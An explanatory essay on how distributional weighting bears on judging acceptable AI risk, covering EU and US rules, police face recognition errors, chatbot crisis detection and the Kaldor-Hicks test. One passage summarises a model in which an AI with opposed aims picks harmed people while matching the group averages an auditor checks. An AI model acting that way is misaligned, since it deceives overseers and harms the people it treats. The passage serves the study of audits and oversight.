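# Distributional weighting in judgements of acceptable AI risk

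## Acceptable risk and the question of who bears it

Distributional weighting is a way of comparing gains and losses that fall on different people. An assessor multiplies each gain or loss by a distributional weight that depends on who receives it, usually on their income and sometimes on how badly off they are in other respects. Economists devised the method for judging public projects and regulations. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system can do more good than harm in total while its harms fall heavily on a few people and its benefits spread thinly over many others.

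Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a system has to judge whether its risk is acceptable. A risk is acceptable when the decision maker judges that imposing it is permissible, given the benefits and the alternatives. The same probability of harm can therefore be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. Surgeons will offer an operation that kills one patient in a thousand when the untreated disease kills one in three, but they will stop offering it once a safer operation works as well. Similarly, engineers can measure how often a system misclassifies people, but whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much harm the errors do and on what else the decision maker could do.

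In AI, several parties make this judgement at different points. A developer decides whether a system is fit to release. A deploying body, such as a welfare agency or an ambulance service, decides whether to use it on its own claimants or callers. A regulator sets the conditions for both and may be able to order a withdrawal. None of them need be among the people the system might hurt. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), writing on ethical risk in AI, separate three roles a person can have in relation to a risk: deciding about it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. One person can hold all three. The passenger in a self-driving taxi, for instance, chose the ride, gains from it and shares the danger, while a pedestrian crossing in front of the car is only exposed to the danger. People who are exposed and have no say depend on those who decide, and Douglas and colleagues hold the deciders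 ethically responsible for the risks they impose.

### Two invented deployments

In the first invented deployment, fraud screening, a welfare agency uses an AI system to flag claims that look fraudulent. Ten million taxpayers gain a little each because the agency pays out less on false claims. The system also flags 100,000 honest claimants by mistake, and they lose money through late or stopped payments and the cost of contesting the decision. The typical taxpayer in the example has an income well above the national median of $40,000, and the typical claimant has one well below it.

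In the other, emergency-call triage, an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank incoming calls by urgency. Faster ranking saves lives among 10 million people. The system handles the speech of another 100,000 people badly, so it ranks some of their calls too low, and some of those callers die. All figures are relative to what would have happened without the system.

| | Fraud screening | Emergency-call triage |
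|---|---|---|
| Who gains | 10 million taxpayers, median income $60,000 | 10 million people |
| Gain | $20 each, $200m in all | 30 deaths prevented a year |
| Who loses | 100,000 wrongly flagged claimants, median income $20,000 | 100,000 people whose speech the system handles badly |
| Loss | $1,500 each on average, $150m in all | 20 deaths caused a year |
| Benefits minus harms | $50m | 10 fewer deaths a year |

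Both deployments do more good than harm in total, but the totals would be the same if the harm fell on other people, because they leave out who bears it. Suppose the errors in fraud screening cost every taxpayer $15 instead of costing 100,000 claimants $1,500 each. The loss would still be $150m and the net gain $50m, but each taxpayer would be $5 better off and nobody would be worse off. Or suppose the 20 deaths from triage errors struck at random among the 10 million people who benefit. Their yearly risk of death would then fall by one in a million, and nobody's would rise. In the original example, their risk falls by three in a million, while the risk of the other 100,000 people rises by one in 5,000.

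### Tests that go beyond the total

Of these approaches, the potential-compensation (Kaldor-Hicks) test is the closest to comparing total gains with total losses. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they pay anything. Equity weights are distributional weights based on income that make a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it. Some government agencies have used such weights in their appraisals. Prioritarianism is the view that the same gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and it concerns people's lives, not only their money. An individual risk limit is a ceiling on the risk that a decision maker may impose on any one person, whatever the total benefits.

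Many moral philosophers accept a harm–benefit asymmetry, the view that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason for providing a benefit of equal size. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, build this into a five-step procedure for public administrators and apply it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They conclude that avoiding the wrongful removal of benefits should take priority over marginal gains in efficiency. That would protect the 100,000 claimants, but it would protect a wrongly flagged millionaire on the same terms. Because the asymmetry concerns the kind of effect and not who bears it, it cannot replace a distributional weight, but an assessor can use both.

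De Fine Licht and Folland also list conditions, taken from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, under which causing harm may be permissible: the victim deserves it, the victim has given informed consent, or the harm is necessary to prevent a greater one. Honest claimants do not deserve to lose $1,500 and have not agreed to it, and it is doubtful that saving each taxpayer $20 prevents a greater harm. The case for the triage system is stronger, since it prevents more deaths than it causes. But that case depends on the deaths it causes being necessary, and they would not be if the ambulance service could route callers the system understands badly straight to a human.

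### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the main AI rules examined here gives a method for weighing one group's harm against another's benefit, although most rest on a judgement that some risk is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and this definition does not include who suffers the harm.

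Both invented deployments would probably count as high-risk under the Act, which brings the heaviest duties. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives two examples that match them closely: a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a human case handler then takes over, and a system that classifies emergency calls by urgency. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the exception for fraud detection in the list of high-risk uses applies to the entry on credit scoring, not the one on public benefits. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the classification guidelines that the Commission presented in May 2026 as a draft that has no timetable for adoption and will not be binding even once final.

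Article 9 concerns the provider, the company or body that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article contains no criterion for that judgement.

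The wording does not mention benefits either, so the provider of the triage system cannot tell from it whether the 30 deaths prevented may count in the system's favour. One provider might subtract 20 from 30 and accept the risk, while another might refuse any system that raises a group's chance of dying, and each could plausibly claim to have followed the wording. Both must first reduce the risk. If better training data would let the system understand the 100,000 callers, the provider has to use that data before judging whether the residual risk is acceptable.

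Two paragraphs of Article 9 touch on who bears the risk. Providers must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. Claimants living on $20,000 a year might well count as vulnerable, but the article gives no guidance on how much weight to give their losses. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. A provider could set a maximum error rate for each group of speakers, which would work much like an individual risk limit, but the article does not require separate thresholds for each group.

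Article 27 puts a separate duty on deployers that are public bodies, private firms providing public services, or users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. They must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

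Article 27 comes closer than anything in Article 9 to addressing who bears the harm. A welfare agency that carried out the assessment properly would have to record that honest claimants risk losing payments. It would not have to list the $200m gain to taxpayers alongside that risk, because the assessment has no required entry for the system's benefits. Nor would it have to conclude that the risk is acceptable, and Article 27 gives no rule for deciding whether it is.

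Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley (2026) reports. The duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, among them public benefits and emergency calls, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment left Article 9 unchanged and simplified the paperwork under Article 27 by letting a deployer refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of a data protection assessment it has already carried out.

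### What US federal agencies must do

American federal agencies are subject to memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to detect fraudulent use of government services or for the safety-critical functions of emergency services. Either invented deployment would therefore be presumed high-impact if a federal agency ran it.

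Before deployment the agency must complete an impact assessment. It sets out the expected benefit compared with existing processes, the costs and any savings, and the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An agency reviewer who took no part in development adds comments, and an official then signs the last item, "risk acceptance". Here, unlike in Article 27, benefits and harms appear in one document and a named person has to decide. The assessment does not have to break down gains and losses by group. It must include unlawful discrimination among the anticipated harms, but federal discrimination law does not generally protect people for being poor, so the claimants' low income could go unrecorded. The callers are more likely to appear in the assessment if the system fails them because of a disability or a foreign accent.

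The memorandum also gives affected people, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An effective appeal could reduce a claimant's loss, but it does not help the signing official decide how much loss to accept. The memorandum's rule for trading off risks is based on total risk. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if applying it "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". Under that wording, an officer could drop a protection for the 100,000 badly understood callers because the delay would cause more deaths among the other 10 million than the protection would prevent.

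Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place or stop using the systems concerned. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a handful of departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, missed the date. There is also pressure to narrow the high-impact category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the uses that need closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A welfare agency could similarly argue that its fraud screener only suggests claims for a human to examine. The European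 Commission's example of flagged benefit applications rules out that argument in the EU, at least as the Commission reads the law.

### General-purpose models and company frameworks

The rules so far concern particular uses. The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which other firms build into their own products. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter covers systemic risks from the models themselves, so it would not apply directly to the fraud screener or the triage system.

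A company that signs the code commits to writing down its criteria for accepting a systemic risk. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for uncertain tests and safeguards that may fail, and proceeds with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this finding and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

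CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers themselves choose how much risk to accept, although other stakeholders may tolerate less. Setting the criteria in advance at least keeps a company from relaxing them as a launch approaches. The process takes little account of who bears the risk. Samwald and colleagues mention surveys and interviews about effects on vulnerable groups as one possible source of information. One of their example risk estimates multiplies a range of probabilities by a range of damage in euros, which again gives a total without showing who would bear the damage.

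Company safety frameworks apply the same approach more concretely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published sample wording that developers can adapt for their own frameworks. Under it, a developer decides whether a risk is unacceptable based on model evaluation results, threat analysis, the potential scale and probability of harm, and a margin for uncertainty. The sample tier for cyber offence depends on whether a model can carry out attacks of a given sophistication on its own. These criteria do not include the victims' circumstances, so an attack that emptied the accounts of a million pensioners would rank the same as one that took the same sum from a million high earners.

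## Finding out who gains and who is harmed

The rules described so far do not require anyone to set out gains and losses group by group, so an assessor who wants to apply a distributional test must first compile that record. The assessor starts by listing everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and then chooses a baseline, which describes what would happen without the deployment. For each group, the assessor estimates the size of the benefit or harm and the chance that a member experiences it. The last step is to look at differences within each group, because a group's average can hide large losses to a few members.

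### Listing everyone affected

Finding out who gains and who is harmed works better if it starts from what the system changes, such as a payment or the speed of an ambulance, and follows each change to the people it reaches. Starting from the system's users misses people, because caseworkers use the fraud screener, while the taxpayers who gain from it and the claimants who lose by it do not. A stopped payment affects the claimant's children as well as the claimant. Reports of stopped payments may also deter eligible people from claiming, and those people will not appear in the agency's record of errors. In triage, the caller is often not the patient. When a grandmother calls for help for a child, the child may be harmed if the system has trouble understanding her accent.

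| Group | Number | Effect compared with the baseline | Chance for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud screening** | | | |
| Taxpayers | 10 million | Gain $20 | Close to certain |
| Wrongly flagged claimants | 100,000 | Lose $1,500 on average | Depends on the number of honest claimants |
| Others who live on those claims | Not counted | Share the loss | Not estimated |
| Eligible people afraid to claim | Not counted | Lose the whole benefit | Not estimated |
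| **Emergency-call triage** | | | |
| People whose calls the system handles well | 10 million | 30 deaths prevented a year | 3 in a million |
| People whose speech it handles badly | 100,000 | 20 deaths caused a year | 1 in 5,000 |
| Patients who rely on such a person to call | Not counted | Slower ambulance | Not estimated |

An assessor who deletes the uncounted rows treats those losses as zero, so the gaps should stay in the table.

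The 100,000 people in the fraud screening case have already been harmed by the system, whereas the 100,000 in the triage case are exposed to a danger that kills 20 of them a year. To find the risk facing an honest claimant before any flagging starts, the agency has to divide the number wrongly flagged by the number of all honest claimants. If there are 2 million honest claimants, each has a 1 in 20 chance of a wrongful flag. The record needs both the number exposed and the number harmed, because some of the later tests judge a distribution ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and others judge it ex post, by how people end up.

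### Choosing the baseline

Without the triage system, dispatchers would still misjudge some calls. Suppose their mistakes would kill 12 of the badly understood callers a year, and the system's mistakes kill 32. The system then causes a net 20 deaths a year, the figure in the example. But the 32 need not include the 12 who would have died through dispatchers' mistakes. If the two groups do not overlap, the system kills 32 people who would have lived and saves 12 who would have died, which the net figure does not show.

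Comparing the present with the past is a common shortcut, but it can't separate a system's effects from other changes. According to the UK Home Office's announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), fixed face-recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and police reported 10.5% less crime there than a year earlier. Crime might have fallen without the cameras, and police would have caught some of the 173 people by other means. To estimate the cameras' effect, an assessor would need to know how crime and arrests changed over the same months in similar districts without them.

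The assessor should compare the system and its alternatives with the same baseline. For the triage system, one alternative is to send callers it understands badly straight to a human. Interested parties will often prefer different baselines. A vendor would like to compare the fraud screener with no screening, under which the agency pays every false claim, while claimants' advocates might compare it with careful screening by hand. If the assessor writes the baseline down before estimating anything, nobody can quietly change it after seeing the results.

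### Looking inside each group

The wrongly flagged claimants lose $1,500 on average, but suppose that 90,000 of them get their money back within weeks and lose $500 each, while the other 10,000 go months without payment and lose $10,500 each. The total is still $150m, but a tenth of these claimants bear 70% of it, each losing more than half a typical claimant's yearly income. This concentration makes the loss worse once the assessor weights dollars by income. An agency that records only the number of errors and the total repaid cannot distinguish this from an even spread, so it has to record the loss in each case, or at least in a random sample of cases.

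Sometimes the assessor knows how a group fares on average but cannot observe who within it gains. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model this situation for a designer who hands decisions to an AI whose aims may differ from the designer's. The designer knows only what share of each group a treatment would help. Treating someone counts as +1 if it helps them and −1 if it harms them, and leaving someone untreated counts as 0.

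If treatment would help 60% of a group and harm the other 40% by the same amount, treating everyone gives an average benefit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per person. Now suppose an AI that can tell exactly who would benefit chooses which 60% to treat. If it shares the designer's aim, it treats only the people who would benefit, and the result is 0.6. If its aim is the opposite, it treats all of the 40% whom treatment harms and fills the quota with 20% whom treatment helps, which gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The group's average success rate and the number of people treated are the same in both cases, so an auditor who checked only those two figures would approve an AI that had deliberately chosen the people treatment would harm.

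### Chatbots and users in crisis

According to estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was over a million people (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025) and 0.07% was about 560,000. The categories overlap, so adding them would overcount the people affected.

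These shares describe what OpenAI's detection methods flagged. The company accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and a detector catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.15% of users, and two in five of those will not be planning suicide. In that report, OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to do this calculation for its own detector, and it warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

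Even a detector that found every user in distress would not show whether the chatbot had harmed them. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. Some of them may open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. The baseline for these users is whatever they would otherwise have done, such as confiding in a friend, searching the web or telling nobody. To estimate harm, an assessor would have to compare what happens to them with what happens to similar people who had no chatbot, or a different version of it. A staged release could provide part of that comparison, because some users in crisis would get the new model while others kept the old one. The assessor would also need to learn what happened after the conversation, for instance from hospital records that users had agreed to share.

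OpenAI's evidence about how the chatbot replies goes a little further. The company estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65%, both in difficult mental health conversations and in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not say what share of responses in ordinary traffic fell short before the update. A 65% cut leaves 3.5% of responses failing if 10% failed before, and 0.35% if 1% did. In the company's hardest test conversations, compliance with its standards on suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91% between the two versions of GPT-5. The remaining 9% is a poor guide to how often responses fail for the average user, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to go wrong. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is some doubt about what counts as a failure.

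The assessor therefore knows roughly how many users the detector flags in a week, can only estimate how many of them are in crisis, and has to guess how the chatbot affects them. The number of people flagged over a year is also uncertain, because the same people may be flagged repeatedly. At a weekly rate of 0.15% of 800 million users, the yearly total could be 1.2 million if the same people are flagged every week, or about 62 million if no one is flagged twice.

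A list based on these data would include only current users. It would leave out users who had died, as well as parents, partners and children who live with someone in a psychotic episode and may also be harmed. It would also miss a benefit, because the weekly shares do not separate people the chatbot persuaded to ring a crisis line from people it made worse.

### Police face recognition

Researchers have measured the errors of police face recognition much more directly. When UK police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a doorbell camera or a phone, they can search for the face in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million custody images, which police take when they detain someone. The software scores each stored face for similarity to the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. Police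 are supposed to treat the results as leads, have trained people check them by eye, and look for other evidence before acting.

For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that searches this database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of women and men from each of three broad ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the database included the volunteer's own picture, so the software should have found it. In the other 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

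| Match threshold | Volunteer found when present | False match, all | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
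| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

How unequal this looks depends on whether the assessor uses the ratio between the two false match rates or the gap between them. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black volunteers produced false matches more than 130 times as often as searches for White volunteers. At 0.70 the ratio was only about four, but the gap had grown from 5 percentage points to 39. A lower threshold can therefore make the ratio look fairer while leading police to pursue many more innocent Black people. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, while the gap is much more precise.

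At 0.80, the false match rate among Black volunteers was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so a table by ethnicity alone would overstate the rate for Black men more than tenfold. The false match rate was also higher for volunteers aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the software now missed 17% of Black men who were in the database, about 10% of White men and 1% of Asian men. A miss may help an offender, and it harms the victim of a crime that police do not solve. The laboratory's data do not include information about the victims, so an assessor would need crime records to find out which groups lose most from a higher threshold.

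A false match directly harms the person whose custody picture resembles the suspect's, not the suspect. Most of these lookalikes belong to the same demographic group as the face in the search, so the pattern of harm depends partly on whose faces police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results assuming that searches follow the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the false top matches but only about 1% of the arrests. Asian men made up 27% of the false matches and 7% of the arrests, while White men made up 29% of the false matches and 69% of the arrests.

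The test results are not enough to work out how many people the police system wrongly suggests. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so the software has more chances to find a lookalike. It is also not balanced by sex and ethnicity. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas police sometimes search with blurred images. The Home Office has not disclosed the threshold in use, but it says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are common and unequal across groups.

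Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision a month later when forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the true matches, so many of the lost leads may have been false. But if poor-quality images score lower even when they show the right person, the higher threshold could also have discarded many correct leads. Without a record of which leads were correct, nobody can tell how many true and false leads the police lost.

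More recent figures suggest that the number of leads has risen again. In the year to March 2026, police ran 291,341 of these searches, and about 216,000 (74%) returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's blog post that cites the police inspectorate. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. It found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that in a few cases officers had acted inappropriately on one. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake. The harm can be severe when checks fail,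 as when US police wrongly jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months based on a face-recognition result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, has better data on outcomes. In 2024–25 London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 on a different scale. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct and led to 962 arrests. The ten errors are 0.5% of alerts, but POST gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%, so an assessor should record the count as well as the rate. The choice of threshold matters here too. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that an earlier laboratory test found significantly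 more false matches for Black subjects at 0.58 and 0.56.

The Home Office describes the replacement for the Cognitec software, which will be available to police forces from 2027, as free of bias. It earlier made the weaker claim that the new software has settings with no significant demographic variation. A test with a few hundred volunteers can miss a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software returned a false match in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women, and the laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be statistically significant.

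The people affected in this case include suspects, victims and police, but also an easily overlooked group: people who are in the database without having been convicted of anything. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, describe large numbers of people in the database whom police never charged, and inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. A person who has never had a custody picture taken cannot come up as a false match in these searches, whatever their ethnicity, so the risk of a false match falls entirely on people the police have detained at least once.

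### Gas turbines and the neighbours of a data centre

In the third case, people can be at risk without any contact with the AI. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run the chatbot Grok, and installed gas turbines to help power it. Grok's users live all over the world, but the exhaust reaches nearby neighbourhoods first. One of them is Boxtown, a mostly Black community that formerly enslaved people founded after the Civil War. That part of the city already had heavy industry before the data centre opened.

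Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles downwind. To estimate the harm, an assessor first multiplies the number of turbines by their running hours and hourly emissions to get the tonnage. A dispersion model then combines the tonnage with wind and terrain to predict the added pollution at each address. The assessor uses health studies to estimate the extra illness and death at that concentration. Errors in the first step carry through the rest, so doubling the running hours roughly doubles the predicted pollution.

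In Memphis the parties disagreed about the starting point. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, although xAI had applied for a permit for 15. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines and capped their nitrogen oxide emissions at 87 tons a year. The estimate is more than ten times the cap, but both figures can be sound because the cap covers fewer turbines and assumes working pollution controls.

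The air measurements were also inconclusive. City officials sampled the air at three places in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels, but they did not test for ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found in satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site was 79% higher than before the data centre opened. However, peaks can rise much more than the average that residents breathe over a year, and a before-and-after comparison has the same weakness here as in Croydon. Records show the number of turbines and their permitted emissions, but estimates of the extra illness in any one neighbourhood are still guesses based on models.

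The baseline is debatable too. If xAI had waited for grid power, plants elsewhere would have burned some of the fuel and other people would have breathed the exhaust. If it had built the data centre in another town, Boxtown would have avoided the extra pollution, but another neighbourhood might have been exposed to it.

A list of the people affected that starts from Grok's users leaves out Boxtown. Even with Boxtown added, it can leave out people across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI has also run turbines, and people further downwind, because ozone forms as the exhaust drifts. Within Boxtown, the same air is more dangerous for a child with asthma than for a healthy adult next door, and a neighbourhood average would not show that difference.

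## Testing whether the winners could compensate the losers

Once an assessor has recorded each group's gains and losses, the simplest test is the potential-compensation test. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each published a version of it in 1939.

### Kaldor's and Hicks's test

In the 1930s economists disagreed about whether they could recommend policies at all. They could agree that a change was an improvement if it helped some people and hurt nobody, but almost every policy hurts someone. Judging whether the gains were larger than the losses seemed to require measuring one person's satisfaction against another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared this to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles.

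Kaldor (1939) proposed a weaker test, which a policy passes if the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that had kept landlords' incomes high. If everyone else gained enough to compensate the landlords fully, an economist could recommend the repeal, and whether to actually pay them was a political question.

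Hicks also left the decision to pay compensation to politics, but he worried more about the consequences. Reformers had usually paid the losers nothing, he wrote, so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He advised economists to consider each reform together with a scheme for compensating the losers, and to count the cost of the scheme itself. Some reforms with small gains would then no longer be worth making.

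In a footnote, Hicks discussed the "hard-boiled" view that losers deserve nothing because they should have allowed for the risk. He thought it probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. This view might apply to a bookkeeper who loses work to new software. It is much less convincing for the two hypothetical deployments, because an honest claimant cannot plan for a false accusation, and people do not learn to speak with ambulance software in mind.

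### Adding up willingness to pay

Cost-benefit analysis applies the test by adding up sums of money. For each person who gains, the analyst estimates the most that person would pay to have the change. For each person who loses, the analyst should in theory estimate the smallest payment that would leave that person no worse off. The change passes if the winners would pay more in total than the losers would need.

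In fraud screening, each taxpayer could contribute $15, which would give every wrongly flagged claimant $1,500 and leave each taxpayer $5 ahead. The system therefore passes the compensation test by $50m a year, even if taxpayers never pay the compensation.

Triage is harder to fit into the test because nobody can compensate a caller who has died. Analysts avoid this problem by applying the test before anyone knows who will die. People accept money for small added risks, such as higher pay for dangerous jobs, and economists derive a price, the value of a statistical life, from such choices. If everyone puts the same price on an expected death, the system passes whatever that price is, because it prevents 30 deaths and causes 20. If the ambulance service could name the 20 callers in advance, those callers might refuse any sum, and the system would fail.

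### A change and its reversal can both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example by the legal philosopher Coleman. In this example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, own wheat and cotton, and both would rather have one unit of each than two units of either.

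| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ben | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the change, Ben could give Ann one unit of cotton. Ann would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to her original two of wheat, and Ben would have one unit of cotton, as he did before the change, so the change passes the test. Now suppose someone proposes to undo the change. Back in the original position, Ann could give Ben one unit of wheat. Ben would then have one unit of each, which he prefers to two of cotton, and Ann would have one unit of wheat, as she does after the change, so undoing the change passes too.

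In 1940 Hicks published a reversed version of the test, in which a change passes if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. Scitovsky's remedy was to require a change to pass both versions. The change in the example fails the 1940 version, because Ann could get Ben to give it up by giving him one unit of wheat.

Critics have used the paradox to argue against cost-benefit analysis altogether. Just and colleagues reply that it seldom arises in practice. Suppose society's capacity to produce stays the same. Let *P* be the total the winners would pay for the change, minus the compensation the losers would require. Let *A* be the total the winners would have to receive to go without the change, minus what the losers would pay to avoid it. The change passes if *P* is above zero, and undoing it passes if *A* is below zero. For anything that people want more of as they get richer,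 each person adds at least as much to *A* as to *P*. So if *P* is above zero, *A* is too, and undoing the change fails the test.

This leaves goods that people want less of as they get richer, and technologies that let society produce more of one thing but less of another. The triage system is roughly the second kind, since it gives most callers a faster ambulance and some a slower one. Just and colleagues reply that real policies come in many versions, and that the paradox disappears once an analyst compares the best of them. For triage, the better version sends callers the system understands poorly straight to a human. The paradox also disappears if the winners actually compensate the losers.

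### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The proof by Just and colleagues relies on people demanding at least as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The two sums are close for small everyday purchases. They can be far apart for a serious imposed harm, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. A claimant living on $20,000 a year might be able to pay only $1,000 to prevent a wrongful flag that could cost them their home, but refuse to accept the flag for less than $2,500.

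Measuring a harm by what victims would pay to avoid it assumes that they must buy their safety from the deployer. If they are entitled not to be harmed, the right measure is the compensation they would accept. Using this measure can change whether a system passes the test. Fraud screening passes only if wrongly flagged claimants would accept less than $2,000 each on average, because 100,000 payments of $2,000 would use up the $200m gain. Their $1,500 loss leaves out the distress of a false accusation, which could easily add $500. Triage fails if the badly understood callers would demand at least one and a half times as much for each unit of added risk as the other callers would pay for each unit removed.

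The gap also means that the result can depend on whether the system is already running. Suppose each claimant would demand $2,500 to accept the system but could pay only $1,000 to avoid it. Before launch, compensation would cost $250m and taxpayers would gain only $200m, so introducing the system fails the test. Once it is running, claimants could offer taxpayers at most $100m to switch it off, and taxpayers would want $200m, so removing it fails too. An agency that launches first and assesses later therefore faces an easier test.

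Some people might value their autonomy so highly that they would not accept any sum. Klein (2010) posted a passage in *Department of “Duh”* pointing out that one such person is enough to make every change fail the test, and that a large population is likely to include one. The test gives usable answers partly because analysts use average values, or measure what people would pay, instead of asking each loser to name a price.

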